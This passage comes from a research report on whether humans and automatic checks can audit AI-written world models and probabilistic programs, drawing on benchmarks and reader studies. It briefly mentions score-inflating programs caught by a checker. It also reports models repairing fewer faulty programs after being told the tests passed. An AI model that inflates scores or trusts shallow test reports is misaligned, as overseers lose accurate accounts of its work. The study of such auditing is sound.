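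Two of the rules for skeletons show how much the predictions depend on the weights. The idle rule keeps every skeleton where it is, and the moving rule lets it stay or move a step in either direction along each axis. Read literally, the idle rule gives movement a probability of zero, which would rule out movement whenever the rules are multiplied together, so the software presumably leaves a little probability for other outcomes. Suppose that the idle rule gives 98 per cent to staying and 1 per cent to each neighbouring position, and that the moving rule treats all three positions equally. The skeleton then stays put 98 per cent of the time if the idle rule has a weight of 1, and about 56 per cent of the time if the weight is 0.2. The moving rule's weight makes no difference, because a rule that treats all outcomes equally cancels out.

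Khan and colleagues tested the models by having them rank 7 to 11 candidate next states, of which one was real and the others broke the game's rules. The mean reciprocal rank in the table is the average of 1 divided by the real state's position in the ranking.

| Model of the game | Real state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 0.322 |
| WorldCoder's single program | 0.0% | 0.264 |
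| OneLife's rules, weighted by PoE-World's method | 10.8% | 0.351 |
| OneLife's rules without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 |
| OneLife's rules with fitted weights | 18.7% | 0.479 |

The test disadvantages WorldCoder, which was designed for environments without randomness. The last two rows matter most to an auditor. An auditor who reads the rules but ignores the weights is examining roughly the 13 per cent model. More than half of OneLife's advantage over guessing on the first measure, and about a third on the second, comes from the weights, which appear in no rule.

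The best model also ranks the real state first less than one time in five. It can still be useful for planning. Khan and colleagues simulated two plans in each of three situations, and the model ranked the better plan higher every time. Random choice would do this one time in eight, so the evidence is modest. In the situation that involved fighting zombies, the plans actually scored 2.0 and 1.0, but the model predicted 2.03 and 1.67.

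A collection of rules is easier to audit in parts than a single program. An expert can check, correct or delete one rule without reading the others, and can give the rules about zombies to someone who knows how zombies behave. But to find out what a skeleton will do next, the reader has to find every rule that applies to its position and then look up the weights. In a single program, the reader can follow the lines that change the skeleton's position in order.

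OneLife also assumes that, given the current state and action, every quantity changes independently of the others. This assumption is in the formula that combines the rules' predictions, not in any rule, so an expert who approved each rule would never see it. A power grid model built this way could treat line failures as independent even though none of its rules did.

### A graph with networks behind it

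*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) models two simulated businesses, a coffee shop and a theme park. It represents all deterministic events, such as paying for a new ride, in Python, with separate functions for the effects of actions, automatic daily changes and the conditions that make an action possible. When a prediction fails, a language model adds, removes or replaces one function at a time.

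For uncertain quantities, the reader gets a graph in which an arrow from satisfaction to customers means that the number of customers depends on satisfaction. A language model drafts the graph, and a search then improves it using the data. In the coffee shop simulator, the search found this link, which the simulator's written description didn't mention. It also added a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk. A café owner might well question that link at a glance, knowing that both stocks fall when customers order lattes.

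The graph doesn't show how strong an effect is, or even its direction. Neural networks contain that information, one for each uncertain quantity, and a reader has to probe them by changing the inputs. Still, the graph has a large effect on decisions. Lymperopoulos and colleagues used several versions of the model to plan 50 days of coffee sales:

| How the model links uncertain quantities | Average final budget |
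|---|---|
| Graph from a language model, improved with data | 9,951 |
| No links between quantities on the same day | 4,853 |
| Graph from a random start, improved with data only | 1,670 |
| Chain in random order | 988 |

The four versions predicted the next day about equally well, so an auditor couldn't have used prediction errors to decide which to trust. Reading the graphs might have helped, because a chain in random order would probably contain links that make no sense to anyone who has worked in a shop. This experiment used the real simulator for everything deterministic, so it tests only the graph and its networks. In the theme park, the planner also relied on the Python functions. It avoided bankruptcy for all 50 days in 95 per cent of runs, against 47 per cent with the random chain and 29 per cent with no links. The theme park graph covers only six uncertain quantities, which the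 researchers selected to keep the search manageable.

Lymperopoulos and colleagues call their model more interpretable than WALL-E, a system that uses a language model to predict each next state. The claim is reasonable as a statement about what a reader can inspect, since WALL-E has some explicit rules about which actions are possible but no explicit account of how the state changes.

### Who has read these models

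The people who built these models are also the ones who vouch for their readability. Li and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, and Murphy all report results on prediction, and some on planning, but none of those results come from testing what an outside reader understood from the output. The builders also read under unusually good conditions, because they know the simulator or the game and choose which examples to print. Khan and colleagues print six rules, and somebody who has played Crafter will recognise most of them immediately.

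Their demonstrations show that models of a certain size and accuracy can be written in a readable form. The dugong model is six statements long and predicts as well as an expert's program. The Crafter model is a collection of rules that usually ranks some impossible state above the real one. A much more accurate model of the game might need many more rules or rely more on the weights, and nobody yet knows whether its parts would still be easy to read.

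A test with readers wouldn't be hard to set up, because Khan and colleagues already have software that produces impossible states, such as a character teleporting or making a tool without the materials. People who have never played Crafter could rank the same candidate states that the model ranks, one group with the rules and one without. If both groups did equally well, the rules would not have helped readers recognise impossible states, however clear the rules seem to the system's builders.

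## Which errors can be seen in the program text

Even skilled readers would do well on some kinds of mistakes and badly on others. A minus sign in front of a failure rate is visible in the code. But a line that a textbook would recommend can also be wrong for the data at hand, and reading it more carefully doesn't reveal the mistake.

### One line and a safety limit

A busier electricity network than the one in the ten-line program might have a log that averages 4 faults a day, with a variance of 12. Its repair crews can handle up to 11 faults a day, so a safety specification requires the probability of 12 or more to stay below 1 per cent.

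The ten-line program uses a Poisson distribution. With the rate at 4, it gives

$$P(k \ge 12) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{11} \frac{4^k e^{-4}}{k!} \approx 0.0009$$

That is 0.09 per cent, or about one day in three years, which is well within the limit. But a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 also has a variance of 4, a third of what the log shows. The negative binomial distribution has an additional parameter, φ, for the extra spread. Stan's *Unbounded Discrete Distributions*, a reference page for the modelling language, gives its variance as μ + μ²/φ, where μ is the mean, so φ = 2 produces the required 4 + 16/2 = 12. With these values the chance of exactly *k* faults simplifies to (*k* + 1)/9 × (2/3)ᵏ, and the tail adds up to

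$$P(k \ge 12) = 5 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{12} \approx 0.039$$

Now the chance is 3.9 per cent, or about one day in 26, and the network breaks the limit. In PyMC, which calls φ `alpha`, the difference looks like this:

```python
# 12 or more faults on 0.09% of days
count = pm.Poisson("count", mu=rate, observed=faults)

# 12 or more faults on 3.9% of days
count = pm.NegativeBinomial("count", mu=rate, alpha=2, observed=faults)
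```

A verifier that works from the Poisson version would pass the network. An auditor who has only the code sees a standard distribution for counts in both versions. An engineer might distrust the Poisson line because storms cause faults in clusters, but the network could meet the limit even with some clustering. If the variance were 5 instead of 12, the chance would be about 0.35 per cent. The log can quickly distinguish the two models, since a hundred days should include about two without any faults under the Poisson model and eleven under the negative binomial.

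### Two hundred faulty programs

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how often checks on the data find errors like this one. They wrote 20 designs, each with a correct program, a faulty program that runs without raising an error, and a generator that produces suitable data. They used ten random datasets per design, for a total of 200 faulty programs that cover 14 types of error and, by their count, ten families of model.

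They also divided the errors in advance by whether a competent programmer could flag them from the source alone, without seeing the data. Six of the designs are visible in this sense and fourteen are not. Some examples:

| Kind of model | What the faulty program does | Visible in the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fixes the noise level at 0.05 | Yes |
| Linear regression | Expects a slope of −20, give or take 0.3 | Yes |
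| Logistic regression | Uses an unbounded number as a probability | Yes |
| Linear regression | Leaves out one of two predictors | No |
| Regression with outliers | Uses a normal distribution, which makes outliers nearly impossible | No |
| Counts | Uses a Poisson distribution although the variance exceeds the mean | No |
| Time series | Treats successive values as independent | No |

No programmers took part, so the division between visible and invisible errors is Xu and colleagues' own judgement of what a reader would notice. It also assumes that the reader has only the code and a neutral description of the task. A reader with a list of the dataset's columns could see that the program ignores one, and a reader who knows that the numbers are monthly sales could ask why the program treats February's sales as unrelated to January's. Documenting the modelling decisions would therefore make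 some of the "invisible" errors visible, though probably not the one in the fault program, where the reader needs the number 12.

### What the checks calculate

Xu and colleagues use four kinds of diagnostic. For a posterior predictive check, software computes a statistic *T*, such as the largest value, for each dataset simulated from the fitted model. It then works out how often this is at least as large as in the real data:

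$$u = \Pr\left[T(\tilde{y}) \ge T(y_{\text{obs}})\right], \qquad p_T = \min(u,\, 1-u)$$

Here ỹ is a simulated dataset and *y*_obs is the real one. A value of *p* near 0 means that the model almost never reproduces this aspect of the data. Xu and colleagues apply the check to the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros, and flag the program if any of the four *p*-values is below 0.01.

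The result of a check depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter of its user's guide, works through a Poisson model fitted to negative binomial data. The check on the mean could hardly fail, because the rate parameter settles close to the average of the data, and *u* is 0.49, which looks like a near-perfect fit. For the standard deviation the result is 0, because none of the simulated datasets is as spread out as the real one. The guide recommends statistics that test something other than the fit of a parameter. It also warns that *p* isn't calibrated in the classical sense, so a threshold of 0.01 doesn't mean that 1 per cent of correct models will fail.

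The held-out score averages the model's predicted probability for each new data point over *S* draws from the posterior, takes the logarithm, and averages over the points:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y_i \mid \theta_s)$$

On this score, no model can beat the process that produced the data, except by luck in a small sample. Xu and colleagues flag a program if it scores more than 0.15 below the correct program, a gap at which the correct program gives each new point about 16 per cent more probability on average. If the faults on the busy network follow the negative binomial distribution, the Poisson model scores about 0.4 a day below the correct model, so it would be flagged.

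Sampler diagnostics concern the calculation of the posterior. PyMC and similar software draw values from it in several independent sequences, called chains, and a statistic called R-hat compares them. In its basic form it is

$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{V}{W}}$$

where *N* is the number of draws per chain, *V* is the variance of the chains' averages, and *W* is the average variance within a chain. If the chains have explored the same distribution, their averages nearly agree and R-hat is close to 1. Xu and colleagues reject anything from 1.05 upwards, the point where *V* reaches about a tenth of *W*. They also count divergent transitions, which are moves where the sampler's numerical error blows up, and allow 15. One faulty program in the benchmark describes groups whose averages vary by an unknown amount τ. Mathematically it states a perfectly good model. But the curvature of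 its posterior grows as 1/τ², so no single step size suits both small and large values of τ, and the program had an R-hat of 1.15 and 104 divergent transitions.

Simulation-based calibration, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced, starts from the prior. The software draws a value θ₀ from it, simulates a dataset with that value, fits the model to the simulated data, and counts how many of the *S* posterior draws fall below θ₀:

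$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}[\theta_s < \theta_0]$$

After many repetitions, every count from 0 to *S* should be equally common. If the very low and very high counts are too common, the computed posteriors are too narrow on average. If the middle counts are too common, the posteriors are too wide. Because every simulated dataset comes from the model itself, the method can't show that the model is wrong about the world. The Poisson fault program would pass whether or not there are storms. Talts and colleagues say that the method checks only the computation, and they recommend posterior predictive checks for the assumptions.

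### How many errors the checks find

Xu and colleagues ran the diagnostics on the faulty programs and on the correct ones.

| Checks | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration only | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics only | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks only | 56% | 0% |
| All three of these diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
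| The same, plus the score of a simple classical regression | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus a search through standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and the score of the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Reaching 88 per cent requires the correct program, and anybody who had that wouldn't need to audit another one. The realistic range is 62 to 78 per cent. To reach 78, Xu and colleagues had software fit a small library of standard models and flag any program that predicted clearly worse than the best of them. This works for their benchmark because its correct programs are mostly standard. It would help less where no model in the library was suitable and an AI system wrote a new one for that reason.

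*RefineStat* (2025), one of several systems that run such diagnostics automatically while a language model writes programs, describes the usual set as guarding against both misspecification and poor sampling. The table suggests that different diagnostics guard against each. Simulation-based calibration flags correct and faulty programs equally often, and adding it to the other two diagnostics doesn't improve on their 62 per cent.

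The zero for unit tests is true by construction, because Xu and colleagues define a unit test as a check that the program compiles, runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and they only included faults that let the program run. Software tests can check much more than this. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) turned 17 checks recommended in a widely used statistics textbook into automatic tests. One test checks for counts that vary too much for a Poisson model, and another for too many zeros. The researchers paired the tests with 59 PyMC models in 123 combinations and ran each combination 200 times. The verdict changed between runs in only six combinations, all involving complicated models, so an auditor who repeats such a test will usually get the same answer.

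Jarma and colleagues also used a standard tool to introduce ordinary coding errors into the models, such as replacing a multiplication with a subtraction. Most of the 3,797 altered programs crashed, and none of those that passed the tests had noticeably different distributions. A builder can therefore be very well protected against ordinary coding errors but have no protection against choosing the wrong likelihood.

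According to calculations from Xu and colleagues' figures, the full set of checks caught 93 per cent of the errors that can't be seen in the program text, but only about three-quarters of the visible ones. Its lowest rate was 26 per cent, for programs that skip or distort the step that turns an unbounded number into a probability or a rate, because these programs often still reproduce the mean and spread of the data. Anybody who knows what that step should look like can find the error by reading the program. The checks also caught only 56 per cent of the programs that ignored changes in volatility over time.

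When a check failed, applying simple rules to the result identified the right type of error 61 per cent of the time, or about three-quarters of the time with two guesses allowed. Most of the confusion was among three errors that all make the simulated data too uniform: the wrong distribution for the counts, a prior that excludes the true value, and a prior that conflicts with the data. An auditor can often tell these apart by reading the program, since a prior centred on −20, for example, is easy to spot once there is a reason to look for it.

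### Repair after "all tests pass"

Xu and colleagues then asked 15 language models to repair faulty programs, with up to three attempts each. Some were told only that the program might be wrong. Others got the results of the unit tests, which always passed. The rest got the diagnostics with a plain description, for instance that the spread of the real data was far outside what the program predicts, but no solution.

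On four of the invisible errors, the models fixed 46 per cent of the programs when given the diagnostics, 36 per cent when given only the warning, and 27 per cent when told that all tests had passed. All three differences are statistically significant across 228 matched cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed all 12 of its programs with the diagnostics and 9 with the warning, but only 3 when told that the tests had passed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to false confidence. Two Gemini models did slightly better with the test results than without, but with 12 programs each that could easily be chance.

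The diagnostics helped most when a model could use the hint but hadn't worked out the answer unaided. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fixed 4 of 12 without them and 11 of 12 with them. Its successor, GPT-5.5, fixed 10 of 12 either way, and the small DeepSeek-Coder fixed none. The study had no human participants, and people may react differently to a reassuring test report. Still, an auditor who receives one should find out what the tests check before giving it any weight.

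### Programs that models write from scratch

These errors were all planted. To study errors that arise naturally, Xu and colleagues gave nine language models neutral descriptions of nine kinds of task and asked for complete programs, 45 from each model. Between 74 and 100 per cent of the programs ran, depending on the model. Of the programs that ran, between 15 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) were misspecified when compared with a correct program on held-out data. The main causes were wrong likelihoods, ignored extra variance and parameterisations that make the sampler fail.

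These percentages depend on the tasks, which Xu and colleagues built around data with known difficulties. The AI models also wrote their first drafts from the description alone, and a statistician choosing a distribution for counts without seeing them would sometimes pick Poisson too. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI model makes mistakes in ordinary work, where it can usually look at the data. They do show that a program running without errors is very weak evidence that it is correct.

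*AI4BayesCode* (2026) tests whether an AI system can turn a model description into working code and accurate posteriors. Its benchmark has 136 models, each with data simulated so that the model is correct, which means it can't test whether a description suits the data.

Suppose, for illustration, that 34 per cent of the programs an auditor receives are wrong, as with GPT-5.1's in this experiment, and that the checks catch 78 per cent of the wrong programs and flag 2 per cent of the correct ones. Of every 100 programs, about 72 would pass, and 7 or 8 of those would be wrong. A program that passed would therefore have roughly a one in ten chance of being wrong, down from one in three. This is a large improvement, but still far above the error rate that a safety proof over a year of operation would need.

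The study's closest equivalent to a careful reader was a second language model that reviewed the code of these programs alongside a summary of the data. Seven of the more capable models fixed 71 per cent of their 98 misspecified programs with this review, 84 per cent with the diagnostics, 63 per cent with a general checklist for Bayesian modelling and 46 per cent without any feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, repairing all of its programs without feedback but only 71 per cent with the diagnostics.

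### What the checks leave to a reader

Stan's compiler has an optional "pedantic mode" that checks a program for suspicious statements without running it. It flags parameters without a prior, noise levels that the code allows to go negative, and constants smaller than 0.1 or larger than 10, among other things. It would probably flag three of Xu and colleagues' six visible designs if someone rewrote them in Stan: the noise fixed at 0.05, the slope of −20 and the noise level that the prior confines between 0 and 0.4. It would also flag many harmless programs, such as one that gives a price in euros a prior with a standard deviation of 100, and it would not flag either version of the fault line.

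Programs that improperly inflate their scores, like those Karwowski and colleagues found, are also well suited to automatic checks of the program text. Counting the same data point twice, for instance, is wrong whatever the data are. Their checker for PyMC rejected all 20 score-inflating programs they collected and accepted one that did not inflate its score.

Other errors are visible in the text but hard to recognize until somebody runs the program. A football example in Stan's guide uses a Gamma(0.5, 0.00001) prior for the number of goals a team scores per match. This prior is a published recommendation for analysts who want the data to dominate, and it looks harmless, but its mean is 50,000 goals. In the guide's simulation of 20 matches from the prior, without any data, 19 end with a difference of more than 100 goals. Jarma and colleagues found a smaller problem of this type in their own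 introductory example, a short textbook model for estimating the concentration of organisms in a liquid. An apparently neutral prior on the concentration stops being neutral when the model converts it into the chance that a sample shows growth.

Causal mistakes are harder to catch by checking predictions. In one program high demand might heat the cables, and in another hot cables might raise demand, yet both could reproduce the same records exactly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no predictive test separates such programs. A controller that reduces demand to cool the cables needs the right one, and a reader who knows some physics is better placed to identify it. Xu and colleagues add that a model can also pass predictive checks by being too vague. If it pools all the groups in a dataset and inflates the spread to compensate, the real data may fall well within its predictions.

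Their evidence also comes from small, standard models. They left out mixture models and a small neural network because the sampler failed even on the correct programs, and the diagnostics would have flagged those programs. They therefore call their 2 per cent false-alarm rate a lower bound. They also dropped Gaussian processes, the kind of model the Automatic Statistician wrote, because the held-out score couldn't handle them. Several systems that write world models use neural networks or weighted mixtures of rules, so the figures may not apply to them.

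An auditor therefore needs the program's text, the data and the means to run the program. Suppose the Poisson model of the busy network fails a posterior predictive check, and its author changes the `count` line to a negative binomial distribution but forgets the `tomorrow` line, which makes the forecast. The `replicas` statement simulates only `count`, so the model now passes the check, and its held-out score also improves. But the forecast still gives a 0.09 per cent chance of 12 or more faults tomorrow. Someone who reads both lines will see that they use different distributions.

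## How well people check formal models

The mismatch between the `count` and `tomorrow` lines is obvious once somebody points it out, but it is less clear how many auditors would find it unprompted. Xu and colleagues sorted the errors in their study into visible and invisible ones without testing whether programmers noticed them, and few other researchers have measured how many mistakes readers catch in formal models. The closest studies used logical formulas, a price formula, plots, software models and student projects.

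### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested the common claim that people can readily interpret formal specifications. Signal temporal logic, the STL of the title, is a notation for requirements that hold over time. The 62 participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and carry it home without running into any of the red players, who never move. Each specification limits the plans blue may follow, and participants had to decide whether every plan that meets it wins the game.

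A simple invented specification shows why this is difficult:

$$F_{[0,20]}(\text{blue at flag}) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,20]}(\text{blue away from red})$$

*F* means "at some moment in the interval" and *G* means "at every moment", so the formula means that blue reaches the flag within 20 moves and never meets a red player. Blue could satisfy it without winning by reaching the flag and standing there until the game ends, because the formula doesn't require going home. It still sounds sensible, and some plans that satisfy it do win.

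Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60, deciding whether each specification was valid, could not be met by any plan, or allowed blue to lose. On average they got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. This is better than the roughly 33 per cent expected from guessing at random, but worse than the roughly 50 per cent expected from always answering "valid", since half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

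Participants approved specifications too often. More often than not, they were right about valid specifications but wrong about ones that let blue lose. Both effects were large (Cohen's *d* of 0.82 and −1.12 respectively). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented example, blue taking the flag home is an easy plan to picture.

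An auditor's approval tells us little if the auditor approves faulty models almost as often as sound ones. Suppose half the models an auditor receives are sound, and the auditor approves 70 per cent of the sound ones and 60 per cent of the faulty ones. An approval then raises the chance that a model is sound from 50 to only 54 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why someone might want to test auditors' understanding of a model before accepting their verdict.

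Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly across the three formats. Translating a formula into English doesn't add a missing requirement, so an English version of the example would still let blue stand on the flag. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder to check, although there was a slight trend in that direction and the longest had only 49 symbols.

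Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and verify systems, tended to score somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the thirteen who called themselves familiar were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Across all participants, confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers (*d* = 0.09), so a client would have learned almost nothing from an auditor's statement of high confidence.

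The participants were not domain experts. Most were volunteers from the general public who learned the rules minutes before the test and earned 67 cents for each correct answer plus a five-dollar fee, with no penalty for approving a bad specification. Siu and colleagues point out that real operators would face higher stakes and have some idea of how often the system's specifications are valid.

The task was also one that software could do in principle, since the rules, starting positions and specifications were all fixed. In guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier would do this work, and people would judge whether the rules describe the real world. So the experiment partly tested people on work they wouldn't have to do. But people would still have to decide whether a safety specification rules out everything it should. That requires imagining unwanted plans that satisfy the specification, which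 the participants did badly.

### Trained readers and familiar names

Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 about interpretable temporal logic and found 25 with claims of interpretability. Three cited social-science research to support the claims, and none had asked anyone other than its authors to interpret the specifications. Work on systems that write probabilistic models has the same gap.

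The few earlier experiments they found tested only trained participants. Vinter and colleagues studied computer scientists who knew Z, a specification language, and found that they often relied on everyday reasoning instead of logic. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. When a formula referred to things in the real world, readers tended to reason about those things instead of what the formula stated.

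This last finding is awkward for domain experts, who are useful as auditors because they know what the variables represent. There are good reasons to use descriptive names like `oxygen_level`, but a grid engineer who sees a variable called `storm_rate` may assume that storms raise the number of faults without checking whether the variable enters the likelihood. It would be worth testing experts on the same program with both meaningful and meaningless names.

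Students in a class on specification and verification did better in a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer. They interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent. The highest score was for recognising symbols, which is the part of the task least like an audit.

Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic whether a particular sequence of events satisfies a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers, accuracy was higher than in their own experiment. It was still lower for sequences that broke the formula, and the only set of answers in which correct ones didn't clearly outnumber wrong ones was about such sequences. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Greenman's participants had training and chose between two answers instead of three. Still,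 judging one concrete case is probably easier than judging all possible cases, and Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside the specification. For a probabilistic program, those would be simulated datasets.

### A three-bathroom flat

A reader can also understand a model well and still accept a bad prediction from it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 online workers to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. Participants used a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either its coefficients or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

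The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers used this to construct a test case, an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose predicted price was far too high. They ran four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants recruited | Change to the design | Effect of showing the coefficients on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
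| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | People stayed closer to the bad prediction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | People stayed closer to the bad prediction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing of the model | No significant effect |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction first | People stayed closer to the bad prediction |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No significant effect |

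Participants who saw the two coefficients were the best at predicting the model's output. They understood the model in that sense, but this didn't help them notice when it was wrong. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worse at predicting its output than people who saw none. On ordinary apartments, seeing a simple formula did not significantly change how closely people followed the model's predictions, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates.

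Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because the harm disappeared when a message drew attention to the rooms. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments, where participants guessed the model's output before giving their own price. Those who understood the formula best would have started from a figure that was too high.

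These readers were laypeople asked to price individual apartments, not to judge the formula. An auditor's job is more like that of the researchers who designed the test. The researchers read the coefficient for bathrooms, saw that the formula ignored bedrooms, and worked out which apartment would expose the mistake. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The formula therefore helped them find a flaw in the model, even though it hindered the laypeople using the model.

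The third experiment suggests an easy precaution for audits. Before opening the fault program, a grid engineer could write down how many faults to expect on a calm day and in a gale, then compare those numbers with the model's. An engineer who reads the code first may come to see 2.75 faults a day as reasonable in any weather. The evidence is indirect because the experiment also changed other parts of the design, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues present the idea as something to test.

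### Reading a model from its plots

For domain experts who don't read code, builders may provide diagrams or plots. In *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?*, Taka, Stein and Williamson (2022) tested 26 people on three models shown only as plots. A panel for each pair of variables showed values simulated from the prior. Half the participants could also select a range of one variable and watch the distributions of the others change. After a short training, everyone answered the same 19 multiple-choice questions, such as which parameters affected the outcome and how.

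Most people could answer questions about a familiar design. In the simplest model, one parameter set the average temperature, another set the spread, and a third had no effect. Both groups struggled with the second model, in which a number falls anywhere between *a* − *c* and *a* + *c* with equal probability:

$$\text{random number} \sim \text{Uniform}(a - c,\; a + c)$$

Here *a* sets the middle of the range and *c* sets half its width. Another parameter, *b*, is irrelevant, but it seemed related to the outcome because their plot had a cone shape, which came from having fewer simulated values at the extremes. People who could select ranges were better than those who couldn't at recognising that *b* didn't matter and at spotting a hierarchy in the third model, where one parameter sets the average of another. The two groups did about equally well on many other questions.

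With 13 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences. The interactive group was also more confident overall, including on a question where it was no more accurate. This would be a problem in an audit, because a tool that makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate will lead to more approvals.

The experiment is relevant because it used real probabilistic models, but the participants didn't need any statistical background and the models contained no planted mistakes. Most of the parameters were named with letters, which was reasonable for testing how well people read structure but removed a domain expert's main advantage. An engineer would immediately object to a plot in which wind speed had no effect on line failures, but would have no grounds to object if *b* had no effect on a random number. Taka and colleagues also showed only the prior,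 and they note that the data can obscure a model's structure in plots of the posterior.

### Readable models that can't do anything

In *SYSMOBENCH*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models write formal models of real software in TLA⁺, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. Two experts compared these with human-written models for nine of the systems. They found the AI-written models generally readable, with meaningful names and an understandable structure. They also listed differences, including missing or extra parts, fixed values where the human model had adjustable ones, and odd assumptions about which events must eventually happen. Some differences, such as the shortage of comments, came from the prompt's instructions.

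The comparison didn't test whether people could find errors, which matters because a model can satisfy most of a system's rules and still reproduce little of its behaviour. Cheng and colleagues used automatic checks to compare models with logs of the real software. One of the systems was Etcd, a data store that runs on several servers, which elect a leader to coordinate them. The best-scoring model of Etcd, written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, satisfied 92 per cent of the rules that the system should obey, but correctly reproduced 15 per cent of the kinds of action in the logs.

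They also print an Etcd model from the same language model and method. In simplified form, the part where a server answers a request for its vote contains these two lines:

```text
/\ messages' = messages \cup {reply}
/\ messages' = messages \ {m}
```

The name `messages'` stands for the set of messages in transit after the step, and `/\` means "and". In TLA⁺, both lines describe this same set, though a programmer would probably read them as "send the reply, then delete the request `m`". The first line keeps the request in the set and the second removes it, so they can't both be true, and the step can never happen. No server in this model ever answers a request for a vote, so none ever becomes leader, which is why a rule such as "there is never more than one leader" holds.

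The experts' published list has no category for a step that can't happen. They may have noticed this one, but their task was to describe differences. The model looks right because the action is called `HandleVoteRequest` and involves votes and replies, as someone who knows the election procedure would expect. Running the model to check whether it ever elects a leader would expose the problem in seconds.

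Imperfect models can still be useful. Cheng and colleagues used AI-written models to reproduce five known bugs in earlier versions of the software, without giving any hints about them. Their study is the most realistic of the experiments with people in one respect, because specialists examined AI-written models of real systems. But the specialists could compare these with human-written models, which the auditor of a new world model usually wouldn't have, and software follows its code far more strictly than a power grid follows any equation.

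### Student reviewers and AI reviewers

Probabilistic models of changing systems are closer to the kind of world model that guaranteed-safe AI needs. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews of 72 student projects from a graduate course in time-series analysis at the University of Michigan. The projects used partially observed Markov processes, in which a hidden state changes randomly from step to step and the data are imperfect measurements of it. In an epidemic model, for example, the hidden state includes the number of infected people and the data are the reported cases.

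About five students reviewed each project anonymously, with access to the report and the source code. The instructor evaluated their comments, added to them and posted a combined review. The students received grades for finding weaknesses, so they had more reason to criticise than the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment. In April and May 2026, the researchers had four AI agents review the same projects. All four used Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different instructions, and they could read and run the code.

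On average, each agent found between 32 and 36 per cent of the weaknesses listed in the combined human reviews, and the differences between agents weren't statistically significant. The agent without special instructions also raised about 12 points per project that no human reviewer had raised. Other AI agents decided which points matched. When Lee and colleagues checked a sample of these matches by hand, they judged 75 per cent to be clearly right and 7 per cent wrong, so the percentages are approximate.

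One project modelled a disease in which people who recover can lose their immunity and become susceptible again. The report's equations make the number of people who lose immunity depend on the number who have recovered, *R*. The code used the number currently infected, *I*:

```c
dN_RS = rbinom(I, 1 - exp(-mu_RS*dt));  // the project's code
dN_RS = rbinom(R, 1 - exp(-mu_RS*dt));  // what its equations require
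```

Each line draws a random number of people, each of whom loses immunity during the step with probability 1 − exp(−`mu_RS`·`dt`). With 10,000 recovered people, 100 infected people and a probability of 1 per cent, about 100 people should lose immunity in a step, but the project's code would give about one. All four agents reported the error and none of the human reviewers did, although the mistake is a single letter and anybody who compared the equation with the code could have seen it.

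A related mistake shows why somebody has to review the AI reviewers too. The program added people to the susceptible group without removing them from the recovered group, so the population grew. Two agents pointed this out, but a third proposed a correction that also subtracted newly recovered people from the recovered group, which would have created another error.

Another project's code based the expected number of reported cases on how many people were currently infected, when it should normally depend on new infections since the last report. The agents identified this line. A human reviewer instead noticed a symptom, commenting that the noise in the model might be a poor fit. The comment was useful in the way a failed posterior predictive check is.

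Lee and colleagues explain that human reviewers typically don't read and run source code, so the students' results are weak evidence about what people can find when they do read it. The results do show that five reviewers can have access to a program without any of them inspecting it line by line, so an audit record should probably state which parts each person read.

The human reviews contained 271 points that none of the four agents raised. Lee and colleagues grouped them with help from an AI model.

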